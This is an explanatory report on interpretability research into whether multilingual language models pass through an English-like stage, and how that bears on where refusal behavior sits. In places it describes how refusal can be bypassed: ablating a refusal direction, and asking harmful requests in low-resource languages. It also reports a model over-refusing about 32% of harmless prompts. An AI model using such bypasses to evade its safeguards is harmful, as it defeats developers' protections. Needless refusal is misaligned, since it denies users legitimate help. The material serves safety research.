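# The English pivot and the location of safety behavior in multilingual language models

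## How a multilingual model computes an answer and learns to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece is likely to come next. Most widely used models learned to do this from mainly English text, yet they answer in dozens of other languages. Researchers have found that English words often appear in the middle of the computation when such a model answers in, say, Chinese. They have also found that many models that refuse a harmful request in English will answer it in another language, especially a low-resource language, meaning one with little training text. Whether these two findings have a common cause is still unknown. If refusal depends on an English-like stage inside the model, developers who want a model to refuse in Yoruba might do better to improve how Yoruba text reaches that stage than to collect refusals written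 in Yoruba.

### From a French word to a Chinese one

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, with a translation prompt. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth, "fleur" (flower), and leaves its translation blank. The correct continuation is 花.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama 2). How finely it cuts depends on the language. In the experiment, only 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian words were single tokens. All the Chinese words were single tokens because the researchers chose them that way. Words in low-resource languages tend to be split into more tokens, which the early layers of the network have to combine.

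Each token then gets a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers in the largest Llama 2 model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 80 in that model, and each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

new vector at position *i* = old vector at position *i* + *f*(old vectors at positions 1 to *i*)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own vector, which every layer reads and adds to. The function *f* takes in the earlier positions as well as the current one, so information can move forward along the prompt. By the last layers, the vector at the final position has to reflect both the meaning of "fleur" and the need to answer in Chinese.

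The last step turns that vector into a word. The model multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix *U* with one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token, *z* = *Uh*. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, each proportional to *e* raised to the token's score. 花 has the highest probability, so the model appends it to the prompt and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

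The vector at layer 50 has the same number of dimensions as the final vector, so one can apply the unembedding to it and see which words score highest. Nothing in this procedure requires the vector to correspond to a word in any language. When Wendler and colleagues applied the unembedding this way, "flower" scored higher than 花 in the middle layers, and 花 scored higher only near the end.

### Two doses of English

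Llama 2's vectors, layers and unembedding come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained to predict the next token. According to Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), English makes up 89.70% of the pretraining text. Another 8.38% has no identified language and is partly computer code. German, the next largest, makes up 0.17%, and Chinese 0.13%. The corpus holds two trillion tokens, so even 0.17% comes to 3.4 billion tokens of German.

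Developers have since changed the mix, some of them only a little. Multilingual text makes up 8% of Llama 3's training data, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a study of models' cultural knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models whose developers compared candidate mixes with 5% multilingual text, then raised that share somewhat for the final mix, which covers 17 languages besides English. Much of the remaining data is code and mathematics rather than English prose. Other model families differ more. About 70% of the training data of BLOOM, an older open model, is non-English, according to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers 119 languages and dialects, but its developers have not disclosed the proportions. Llama 2 is at the English-heavy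 end of this range, and much of the early evidence for an English stage comes from it.

Pretraining leaves a model able to continue almost any text, including harmful text. Refusal comes mostly from later safety training. For Llama 2, annotators wrote adversarial prompts and safe answers to them, and the developers trained the model to imitate the answers. After a few thousand of these examples, they switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several answers to the same prompt and picked the safest. The developers trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the chat model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. They also generated answers by adding an instruction to be safe and responsible before the prompt, then trained the model to answer that way without the instruction. In an example from the *Llama 2* report, an early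 version wrote a scam email asking for $10,000 when a user requested one, while a version trained with reinforcement learning declined and explained why.

This second stage was mostly in English too. Annotators could use other languages as a style of attack, but Meta acknowledges that its work on the first chat version concentrated predominantly on English data. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages and that each language needed its own safety data. Meta safety-tuned Llama 3 for eight languages. Of the 144 open safety datasets reviewed in *SafetyPrompts* (2024), 113 were exclusively in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, still describe safety data as heavily English-centric, and the survey *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026)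 says the same of methods and tests. However, some recent open models refuse about as well in translation as in English.

English therefore dominates both pretraining and safety training, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba. It may have processed the Yoruba too poorly to represent the request as harmful. Or it may have represented the harm, but safety training never linked that internal state to a refusal in Yoruba. Both failures look the same in the model's output, which is why so much of the evidence comes from studying models' internal states.

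### What the studies measure

Nearly all of these studies measure refusal, usually through the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call this the attack success rate. In a typical procedure, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages, translated the models' answers back into English, and used a classifier called WildGuard to label each answer as refusal or compliance. Either translation step can introduce errors, which are likely to be worst for the languages of most interest. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned when a model refuses stably and robustly in it, but they give no numerical cut-off.

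A cheaper measure needs only the first token of the answer. Refusals tend to open in a few set ways, in English with "Sorry" or "I", so Wang and colleagues compiled a list of such openings for each language and computed

refusal score = log(total probability of refusal openings) − log(total probability of all other tokens)

The score is positive when refusal openings have more than half of the probability. It is quick to compute and doesn't require translating the answer, but many compliant answers also begin with "I".

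Refusal is only a small part of safety. Meta tested Llama 2's truthfulness, toxicity and social bias with three separate benchmarks, and a model can refuse to explain bomb-making in Thai while repeating a stereotype in the same language. A low compliance rate doesn't show good judgment either. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never complied with Neuwinger and colleagues' harmful prompts, but it also refused about 32% of harmless prompts built to resemble them. That figure may be too high, since expert raters fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Findings about where refusal is located in a model may not hold for honesty or bias, which few of these studies examine.

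### Directions, and ways to intervene on them

To look for refusal inside a model, researchers usually begin with a subtraction. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and average each set:

*v* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, *v*, is a direction in the residual stream. A new prompt's score is the projection of its vector *h* onto *v*, (*v* · *h*) / |*v*|, which measures how far *h* extends along that direction. For example, suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers. If harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), then *v* = (4, 0). A new prompt at (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

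A high score only shows that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the vector while the model runs. Ablation removes a component or direction to see which behavior depends on it. Here it subtracts the part of the vector that lies along *v*, so (4, 7) becomes (0, 7). Steering adds the direction, which moves a harmless prompt's vector from (1, 2) to (5, 2). Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run into another to see what information they carry. If copying the vector from the "fleur" run into a run on "neige" (snow) changes the answer from 雪 to 花, that vector carried the identity of the word.

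The standard result in English comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction whose ablation largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless ones. Removing refusal required ablating the direction at every layer, whereas inducing it required adding the direction at only one layer.

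The direction's meaning is less certain. The method computes candidates at every layer and at several positions just after the user's instruction by subtracting activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, then keeps the candidate that best controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". Its effects also extend slightly beyond refusal, since ablated models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

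Much of the later argument depends on this ambiguity, so this report distinguishes two directions. A harmfulness direction is the difference between a model's average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. A refusal direction is one whose strength changes whether the model refuses. Studies often compute both in the same way, but the two can differ. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, cite earlier work that found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. They computed their own refusal direction by comparing prompts that the model had refused with prompts it had answered, which fits the term better. The idea of a single refusal direction also needs some qualification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, including refusals for lack of ability, and found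 a distinct direction for each. But steering with any of them had much the same effect, so one direction remains a fair approximation for switching refusal on and off.

### Three meanings of "English pivot"

An English pivot is a stage at which a model processes non-English input in an English or English-like form. People use the phrase for at least three different claims.

The lexical claim is that the model translates the input into English words, works on those, and translates the result back. The weaker, semantic claim is that the model works with concepts whose vectors lie nearer to English words than to the words of other languages. The causal claim is that the computation depends on something specific to English, so removing it would damage the answer to a French or Thai prompt too.

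French has two words for a river, "fleuve" for one that flows into the sea and "rivière" for one that flows into another river. English ordinarily has one. Suppose a model's middle-layer vectors for the two French words both lie closest to "river", but differ in a way that lets later layers choose the correct French word. The semantic claim is then true, because the nearest word to both vectors is English, but the lexical claim is false, because translating both into "river" would have erased the difference. Wendler and colleagues interpreted their results in roughly this way, concluding that Llama 2 works in concepts with a bias towards English. They found that much of each middle-layer vector pointed in directions that had little effect on any word's score, which left room for information that no English word carries.

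The causal claim does not follow from either of the others. English words may lie nearest simply because they were so common in the training data, even if no later step uses that closeness. Testing whether a later step does use it requires an intervention, because reading words off the middle layers cannot show this.

### Where safety behavior might sit

In many models, some middle layers represent the same meaning similarly across languages. There are three competing views of the role these shared middle layers play in refusal. The first is that the model decides in English, so refusal carries over to another language to the extent that the model converts prompts in that language into the English-like form that safety training acted on. The second is that the shared layers are not specific to any language, and any language the model has learned well can trigger refusal there without going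 through English. The third is that the model detects harm in the shared layers for most languages, but refusal fails later, when the model turns that internal state into an answer.

Safety interventions can be sorted by whether they act before, within or after this same band of shared layers. Those that act before it change how a prompt enters the shared layers, for example by moving the vectors of a Yoruba request closer to those of its English translation. Those that act within it, such as steering at a middle layer, alter the shared representation. Those that act after it change how the last layers produce words. "Before" and "after" refer to depth in the stack, not time, since every token of the answer passes through all the layers again. Some methods don't fit a single category, since Arditi and colleagues' ablation works at every layer and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them.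 A repair can also act at a different depth from the fault. For example, adding a refusal direction in the middle layers can make up for a harm signal that was already too weak when it arrived there.

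## What the logit lens and tuned lens show about English in the middle layers

Most of the evidence for an English-like stage comes from decoding a middle-layer vector as if it were the model's final one. The logit lens does this without any training, while the tuned lens first applies a trained correction. The two methods can decode the same vector into tokens from different languages.

### Two ways to read a middle layer

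The final vector in the residual stream is the vector at some middle layer, *h*, plus all the updates that later layers add to it. The logit lens treats those later updates as zero and applies the unembedding *U* at once:

logit lens: *p* = softmax(*Uh*)

The lens rescales the vector just before the unembedding, as the model itself does. The logit lens was introduced in 2020 and gave sensible readings on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The predictions in the middle layers moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. This is plausible because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, but a middle layer may not use a direction for the same purpose as the last layer.

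The logit lens often fails to give interpretable predictions. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave none before layer 21 on a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the top-scoring token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens is also biased, because averaged over a large body of text, it gives some tokens far more probability than the model's final output does. Belrose and colleagues measured this gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the same family.

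Their remedy was the tuned lens, which corrects the vector before decoding it:

tuned lens: *p* = softmax(*U*(*Ah* + *b*))

*A* is a square matrix and *b* a vector, and each layer has its own pair. To fit them, one runs ordinary text through the model with its weights fixed and adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the lens output as close as possible to the model's final distribution. At the start of fitting, *A* and *b* change nothing, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. After fitting, it was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. A lens fitted to LLaMA-13B also did about as well on conversations with Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from LLaMA-13B, as a lens fitted to Vicuna itself.

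### Three phases in Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using three tasks. In the translation task, the model has to translate a word, such as "fleur" to 花. In the repetition task, the prompt shows four Chinese words, each written twice, and the model has to repeat a fifth. In the cloze task, the model has to supply the missing word in a sentence, such as "ball" in a sentence about soccer and basketball.

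Each Chinese test word also had a single-token English translation, so the probability of each language at a given layer is the lens probability of one token. When the test word is 花, for example, the probability of "Chinese" is that of 花, and the probability of "English" is that of "flower". These two probabilities need not add up to one, since most of the probability may be on unrelated tokens.

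All three models behaved alike on the translation and cloze tasks. Neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it, and rose sharply over the last five layers. On the repetition task, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's. With German, French and Russian words, the English word's probability rose first even on the repetition task, although copying a word doesn't require translating it.

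In the 70-billion-parameter model, Wendler and colleagues also tracked two quantities that don't depend on any particular word. Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely and zero if one token were certain. Token energy, *E*, measures how closely a vector lines up with the vocabulary as a whole:

*E*² = (average cos² between *h* and each token's vector) / (average cos² between pairs of token vectors)

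A typical token's own vector has an energy of about 100%. On the translation task, the two quantities divided the 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model spends the first phase assembling tokens into words and larger units of meaning. By the second phase it has settled on a concept, so entropy collapses, but energy is still low, meaning that most of the vector has little to do with the next word. In the third phase it turns the concept into a Chinese word and discards the information it no longer needs. The low energy in the second phase is the main reason they did not make the lexical claim and concluded instead that the model uses concepts with an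 English bias, which they attribute to the composition of the training data.

The pattern also held in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. In Estonian, the smallest Llama 2 again went through English on translation prompts. It failed completely on cloze prompts, giving the correct Estonian word a 0% probability after the last layer. That probability had been slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens was decoding English.

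### A worked example

A small invented case shows how a vector can read as English without being English. Suppose vectors have only three numbers. The first separates the languages, with English tokens on the negative side and Chinese tokens on the positive side. The second represents the concept of a flower. The third holds everything else, such as the context or the language in which to answer, and no token's vector extends along it. Let

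*h* = 10 × (0, 0.3, 0.954) = (0, 3, 9.54)

"flower" = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

花 = (0.9, 0.436, 0)

Multiplying and adding gives "flower" a score of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and 花 a score of 3 × 0.436 = 1.31. The ratio of their probabilities is *e* raised to the difference in scores, 1.09, so "flower" is about three times as likely as 花. Because *h* is exactly neutral on the language axis, English leads only because the vector for "flower" extends further along the concept axis than the vector for 花. The third axis accounts for 0.954², or 91%, of the squared length of *h* but has no effect on either score.

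Suppose a later layer adds 3 on the first axis, giving (3, 3, 9.54). The score of "flower" falls to 0.6 and the score of 花 rises to 4.01, so 花 is now about 30 times as likely as "flower". (This ignores the rescaling, which would change the ratio slightly.) The concept coordinate hasn't changed, and no step has converted an English word into a Chinese one. If these two tokens are the whole vocabulary, token energy rises from about 27% to 38%, much like the rise in Llama 2's last ten layers.

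This is a small version of the mechanism that Wendler and colleagues propose. It shows that a model can give an English reading first without ever translating into English. But a model that did translate "fleur" into "flower" and then into 花 would also give an English reading first, so the readings can't establish whether Llama 2 translates through English.

### Would a tuned lens erase the English?

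Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens, although it is generally more accurate than the logit lens. They argued that it would defeat their purpose, because it is trained to match the model's final output, which is Chinese on their prompts. If the middle layers were in an English-like state, the trained correction would tend to convert that state into Chinese and remove the signal they were looking for.

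The invented vector shows how this could happen. Suppose the third coordinate is +9.54 when the answer should be in Chinese and −9.54 when it should be in English. A tuned lens fitted to text in both languages could learn a matrix that adds 0.314 times the third coordinate to the first. The unchanged middle-layer vector would then decode as if it were (3, 3, 9.54), which favors Chinese by 30 to 1, although the model has not yet made that change. A lens fitted only to English text could fit its data equally well with a fixed shift towards English, and the same vector would then decode as "flower". If Wendler and colleagues are right, a tuned lens reading should therefore depend on the text used to fit the lens.

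How a tuned lens is trained seems to affect which language appears in its readings. In *Indic-TunedLens*, Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) fitted a tuned lens for Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, on text in ten of those languages plus English. On a Hindi exam question about monopolies, the standard tuned lens, developed for English-centric models, gave predictions biased towards English tokens, while the new lens increasingly gave meaningful Hindi ones. This is only one example, and Panchal and colleagues present the change as correcting a fault in the standard lens. But a shift from English readings to Hindi ones is also the kind of effect Wendler and colleagues warned a lens could produce.

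English tokens can still dominate the middle layers under a tuned lens, however. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied why Llama3-8B sometimes answers in the wrong language. They applied a tuned lens to its answers to Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese prompts and identified the language of the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers for all four languages. When the model answered in the right language, that language overtook English only in the last few layers. When the model answered in another language, usually English, the right language failed to overtake English. Nie and colleagues do not say what text their lens was fitted to, which weakens the evidence, since a lens fitted mostly to English would be expected to keep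 showing English tokens.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) ran the most direct test in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*. They fitted tuned lenses to text divided evenly among 27 languages and compared them with the logit lens on exam questions in ten non-English languages. They used both lenses to decode short continuations from each middle layer, then identified the language with a classifier. The logit lens gave English substantially more probability, while the tuned lens shifted probability towards the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues consider this consistent with Wendler and colleagues' concern, since the tuned lens may partly collapse whatever is in the middle layers into the final language.

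The same result could also mean that the logit lens overstates English and the tuned lens removes the excess. Bayazit and colleagues also tried a third probe that doesn't use the unembedding. It models each language's vectors at a given layer as a cluster, then identifies the cluster a new vector most probably belongs to. This probe also found less English than the logit lens, especially between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. That lends some support to the idea that the logit lens overstates English. But the clusters come from text labelled by its input language, which favours that language. Each probe therefore has its own bias, and without an independent record of a model's "internal language", nobody can say which one is right. The models in this comparison were also small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

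Wendler and colleagues were therefore right to be wary of the tuned lens, but the logit lens isn't neutral either. A general bias towards English tokens could explain why the logit lens scores "flower" above 花, but not why it finds "flower" instead of "snow". Their evidence that the concept is present by the middle layers is thus stronger than their evidence about which language it is closest to. A target-language reading from a tuned lens is also informative. The tuned lens applies the same matrix and shift to every prompt at a given layer, so if it produces Hindi for Hindi prompts and Tamil for Tamil ones, the middle-layer vectors must already differ according to the language of the answer.

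### Tokens and scripts

Both lenses can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, which has far more whole words in English than in most languages. Of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried, only one was a single token. For words split into several tokens, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. This measure is loose because "fl" begins "flag" and "flat" as well as "flower". They discarded words that began with the same token as their English translation, an overlap that *Getting More from Less* (2024) also reports as a source of error. Some newer tokenizers make the problem worse. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into pieces smaller than a character, so the lens returns fragments that are hard to read.

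Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization affects the computation as well as the measurement. In their main repetition experiment, English was least prominent for Chinese, the only non-English language in which every test word was a single token. They suggest that a word without its own token has to take a longer route through the English-leaning concept stage. Their Estonian results count against this. Almost none of the Estonian words were single tokens, so English should have been most prominent for Estonian, but on the repetition task Estonian behaved most like Chinese and overtook English in the middle layers.

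Text in the Latin alphabet need not be English. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to transliterate words, or write them in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the logit lens showed the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" between layers 20 and 40, before the Devanagari characters appeared. Together these fragments spell the Malayalam word *kaduva* in Latin letters, not the English word "tiger". Across about 130 words, Gurgurov and colleagues counted how often such romanized fragments had a probability above 0.1 in each of the last ten layers. They found these fragments with all five target scripts they tried, in models from both the Llama and Aya families.

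The lens can therefore show Latin letters where the model is representing something closer to the sound or spelling of a non-English word. Wendler and colleagues largely avoid mistaking these for English because they look for the exact English translation. Studies that run a language classifier on the lens's output are more likely to make this mistake. Nie and colleagues classified individual tokens, and a fragment as short as "ka" gives little evidence of its language, so some of what they counted as English may have been romanized Arabic or part of a Turkish word.

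Gurgurov and colleagues then used Hindi and Arabic sentences, each written in both native and Latin script, to compute the difference between the two scripts' average vectors at each layer. Adding this difference while the model ran switched the script of its answer and largely preserved the meaning. The direction towards Latin script also worked on languages that weren't used to compute it, including ones written in Greek, Thai and Cyrillic letters. The opposite direction was less predictable and occasionally switched Polish into Cyrillic and Indonesian into Thai script.

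Gurgurov and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one token position to another, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. They ran the model on a Hindi prompt in Devanagari, copied the outputs of five heads, and inserted them while the model answered the same prompt written in Latin letters. Inserting them at every token switched the answer to Devanagari on all test prompts. Inserting them at the first token alone worked 36% of the time, and using five randomly chosen heads never worked. The five effective heads are all between layers 20 and 30.

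Latin script had no comparable set of heads. Copying head outputs in the other direction had small effects spread across the model. When the researchers set the outputs of the ten most influential heads to zero, 20% of answers that should have been in native script came out in Latin script, but no answers switched from Latin to native script. These models seem to default to Latin script when the signal for another script is missing. Other components must also carry that signal, since 80% of the answers stayed in native script.

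This matters for interpreting the English readings because it separates English from the Latin alphabet, both of which dominate the training data. A model could default to Latin letters and still keep a Hindi sentence's meaning and grammar intact, as romanized Hindi does. The choice of script also doesn't depend on an intermediate step in English. In the models that Gurgurov and colleagues studied, a few late components can change the script while the content stays largely the same.

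### What a lens reading leaves out

Lens readings cannot settle the causal claim, because taking one changes nothing in the model. Gurgurov and colleagues treat their own lens readings as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". The tuned lens has somewhat better causal support. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions that most affected its readings, removed them from the model's vectors, and found that removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This shows that the lens relies on features that matter for predicting the next token, but it doesn't test whether closeness to English is one of them.

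Later layers can still use the part of the vector that a lens cannot read, which is a particular problem for questions about safety. A harmfulness direction could lie almost entirely in that part, like the third axis in the invented example, and a lens would then show no trace of it in any language. We therefore learn little about whether the model represents harm in an English-like way from finding English words in its middle layers.

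At each position in a user's request, the model is predicting the request's next token, so a lens reading there mostly shows candidates for the user's next word. The model may also represent its assessment of the whole request at that position without favouring any particular token. A reading bears directly on refusal only near the start of the answer, where it shows the scores of openings such as "Sorry".

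Early layers are even harder to interpret. In the first half of Llama 2, the logit lens output has an entropy of 14 bits out of a possible 15, which is too close to random to show whether any language is present. If a model loses the meaning of a Yoruba request while assembling its tokens, the loss may happen in these layers, where the lens is least reliable. Training the lens helps only somewhat. At layer 1 of Sarvam-1, Panchal and colleagues' trained lens matched the model's eventual top token about 11% of the time for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati, whereas the logit lens stayed below 2% for most of the Indian languages. Through layers 5 to 20, the trained lens did so only 3 to 6% of the time for those languages.

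Logit lens readings that lack English can also be misleading. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) reports that readings from Qwen-3-32B are mainly English until about layer 55, while those from BLOOM-7.1B, whose training data is more multilingual, give English a probability below 0.1. The difference may well come from the training mix. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often returns the input token in some models, including BLOOM, so part of the apparent Arabic or Hindi in BLOOM's early layers may be tokens repeated from the prompt.

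## The view that models make their decisions in English

Some researchers have concluded that models rely on English by combining lens readings, which can't show this on their own, with interventions. In their view, a model answering in Thai determines the content of its answer in an English-like form in the middle layers, and only the last layers turn it into Thai. If so, behavior learned in English should carry over to every language the model converts into that form. A model that refuses a harmful request in English should also refuse the Thai translation if the two produce nearly the same internal state, and the last layers should write the refusal in Thai.

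This would explain why models often refuse in languages where nobody trained them to refuse, and why they refuse less reliably in languages they have learned poorly. But a shared stage that isn't specific to any language would explain both facts equally well. The case for English therefore needs evidence that English has a special role in that stage.

### Which words appear in English first

The fullest case for this view is in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025), which studied whole sentences instead of one-word answers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It showed no English equivalents before the grammatical words "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence about growing fruit, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken"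 (to grow), which suggests that the model may plan some words ahead in English.

To measure this, Schut and colleagues had each of four models generate 720 sentences, and studied Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each generated word, they gave GPT-4o the English words the lens had decoded and asked it to grade the closest match from 1 to 5. They counted a grade of 4 or 5 as routing through English. On average, about 70% of words met this standard in Gemma-2-27b, 68% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and about 50% in Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often met it, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did in Llama and Aya. So Schut and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests, namely that these models choose content words in a form close to English and handle much of the grammar in the output language.

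The measure is generous because it counts the English word whenever it appears among the decoded words, even if the word in the output language scores higher. Close synonyms count too. In one of the sample gradings in GPT-4o's instructions, "how" counts as a match for the Dutch "waarop" (on which). Each word has about a dozen candidates, so some matches probably arise by chance, although the researchers checked 100 judgments by hand.

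Spelling is another problem. "Water" is both a Dutch and an English word, so finding it in a middle layer shows nothing about which language the model is using. Schut and colleagues mark such words separately in their results. Mandarin avoids the problem, because none of its words look like English ones, and the differences between models are largest there:

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words routed through English | Average tokens per Mandarin test word |
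|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 1 | 71% | 1.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 1.80 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 1.47 |

Wendler and colleagues suspect that models rely more on English for words split into several tokens. Judging by the last column, this could partly explain the English in Mixtral, but Gemma splits Mandarin words about as little as Aya does and still shows far more English.

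The ranking does follow the number of training languages. However, French and German are main training languages for both Mixtral and Llama, and Mixtral routed more words through English than Llama did (63% against 57% in French, 71% against 58% in German). Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less room for separate representations, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and showed less English.

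### Why English vectors steer better

In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues took 72 words, such as "animal", and collected sentences containing each word in five languages. They computed a topic vector for each word from these and a set of contrasting sentences, then used it to steer the model as it continued an open-ended prompt. A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the target word appeared and the text didn't collapse into repetition or nonsense.

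Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. For example, a vector computed from English sentences is usually better for producing a Dutch sentence about animals than one computed from Dutch sentences. Schut and colleagues argue that this is evidence against a language-neutral space. If the middle layers represented "animal" identically in every language, vectors from all five languages should steer about equally well.

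That inference assumes that researchers can measure the vector equally well in every language. Suppose there is one neutral direction for "animal", and each measured vector also contains an unrelated part, such as traces of the particular sentences used. Let the English vector have a cosine of 0.95 with the neutral direction and the Dutch vector a cosine of 0.84. If their unrelated parts have nothing in common, the cosine between the two vectors is

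0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.80

Schut and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages. Suppose an English vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a language-neutral topic direction, and a Dutch vector has 0.84. If the two deviate from that direction independently, their similarity to each other would also be about 0.8 (0.95 × 0.84). An English vector of the same length would then move the model 13% further along the neutral direction than the Dutch one (0.95 / 0.84 ≈ 1.13), only because the model represents English sentences more cleanly. The steering result therefore shows that English is a better source of vectors, but it doesn't show that the space itself is English.

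A later experiment suggests that the English advantage is less general. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, computed vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in six languages and used them to steer four models. Across 408 combinations, a vector from one language raised the share of figurative text in another from 12.1% to 20.4%. In three of the four models, vectors from other languages produced figurative English more often than English's own vectors did (26.0% against 21.9% in Qwen3-8B, with smaller gaps in the other two). The average of several other languages' vectors worked at least as well as the target language's own vector, as one would expect if averaging cancels the unrelated parts and leaves a shared direction. However, the example texts came from different datasets in each language, so some of the differences between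 source languages may reflect the data.

Models also tend to answer in English. Schut and colleagues blended the internal vectors for the same question about a capital city, asked in two languages. The models' accuracy generally stayed between their accuracies in the two languages, which suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact. But the models were most likely to answer in English, which the researchers took as further evidence of an English-centric space. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports the same bias toward English in all eight combinations of model and language pair tested. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 83% of the range of steering settings successfully switched Chinese output to English, while 7% switched English to Chinese. This bias could arise in the last layers, where the model selects its output language, so it is weak evidence about where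 the model decides on content.

### English or the dominant language

If the English-like stage comes from the training data, a model trained heavily on Japanese should have a Japanese-like one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues tested this in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (2025) by comparing Llama 2 with two Japanese models. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on nearly equal amounts of the two languages.

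When the models had to supply a missing word in a Japanese description, the logit lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mixture in Swallow, and mostly Japanese in LLM-jp-3. Japanese also appeared in tasks that involved no Japanese. For example, when LLM-jp-3 translated the French "préparation" into the Chinese 准备, the lens showed the Japanese form, 準備, in intermediate layers. More Japanese appeared when the source or target language was closer to Japanese, while English was more prominent in translation between French and English.

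The intermediate language may also affect the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked, in Japanese, for the official language of "our country". Llama 2 answered "English", while both Japanese models answered "Japanese". Across 49 questions of this kind, Llama 2 favored the American answer from its middle layers until near the final layer. But Llama 2's training data contained very little about Japan, which could produce the same mistake without any English stage.

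English is hard to displace when a model learns it first. Zhong and colleagues examined models that had been trained further in a new language, and most still relied mainly on English in their middle layers, including some whose further training contained no English.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) ran the logit lens on three models over 54 translation tasks. The models were the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages, Llama 3.1-8B, and a Chinese adaptation of Llama 2. When Aya translated English into Chinese, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest, but part of that signal may come from the English word in the prompt, and some of the Japanese may be characters that Chinese shares. Llama showed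 mainly English until the final layers, and the Chinese model showed mainly Chinese throughout.

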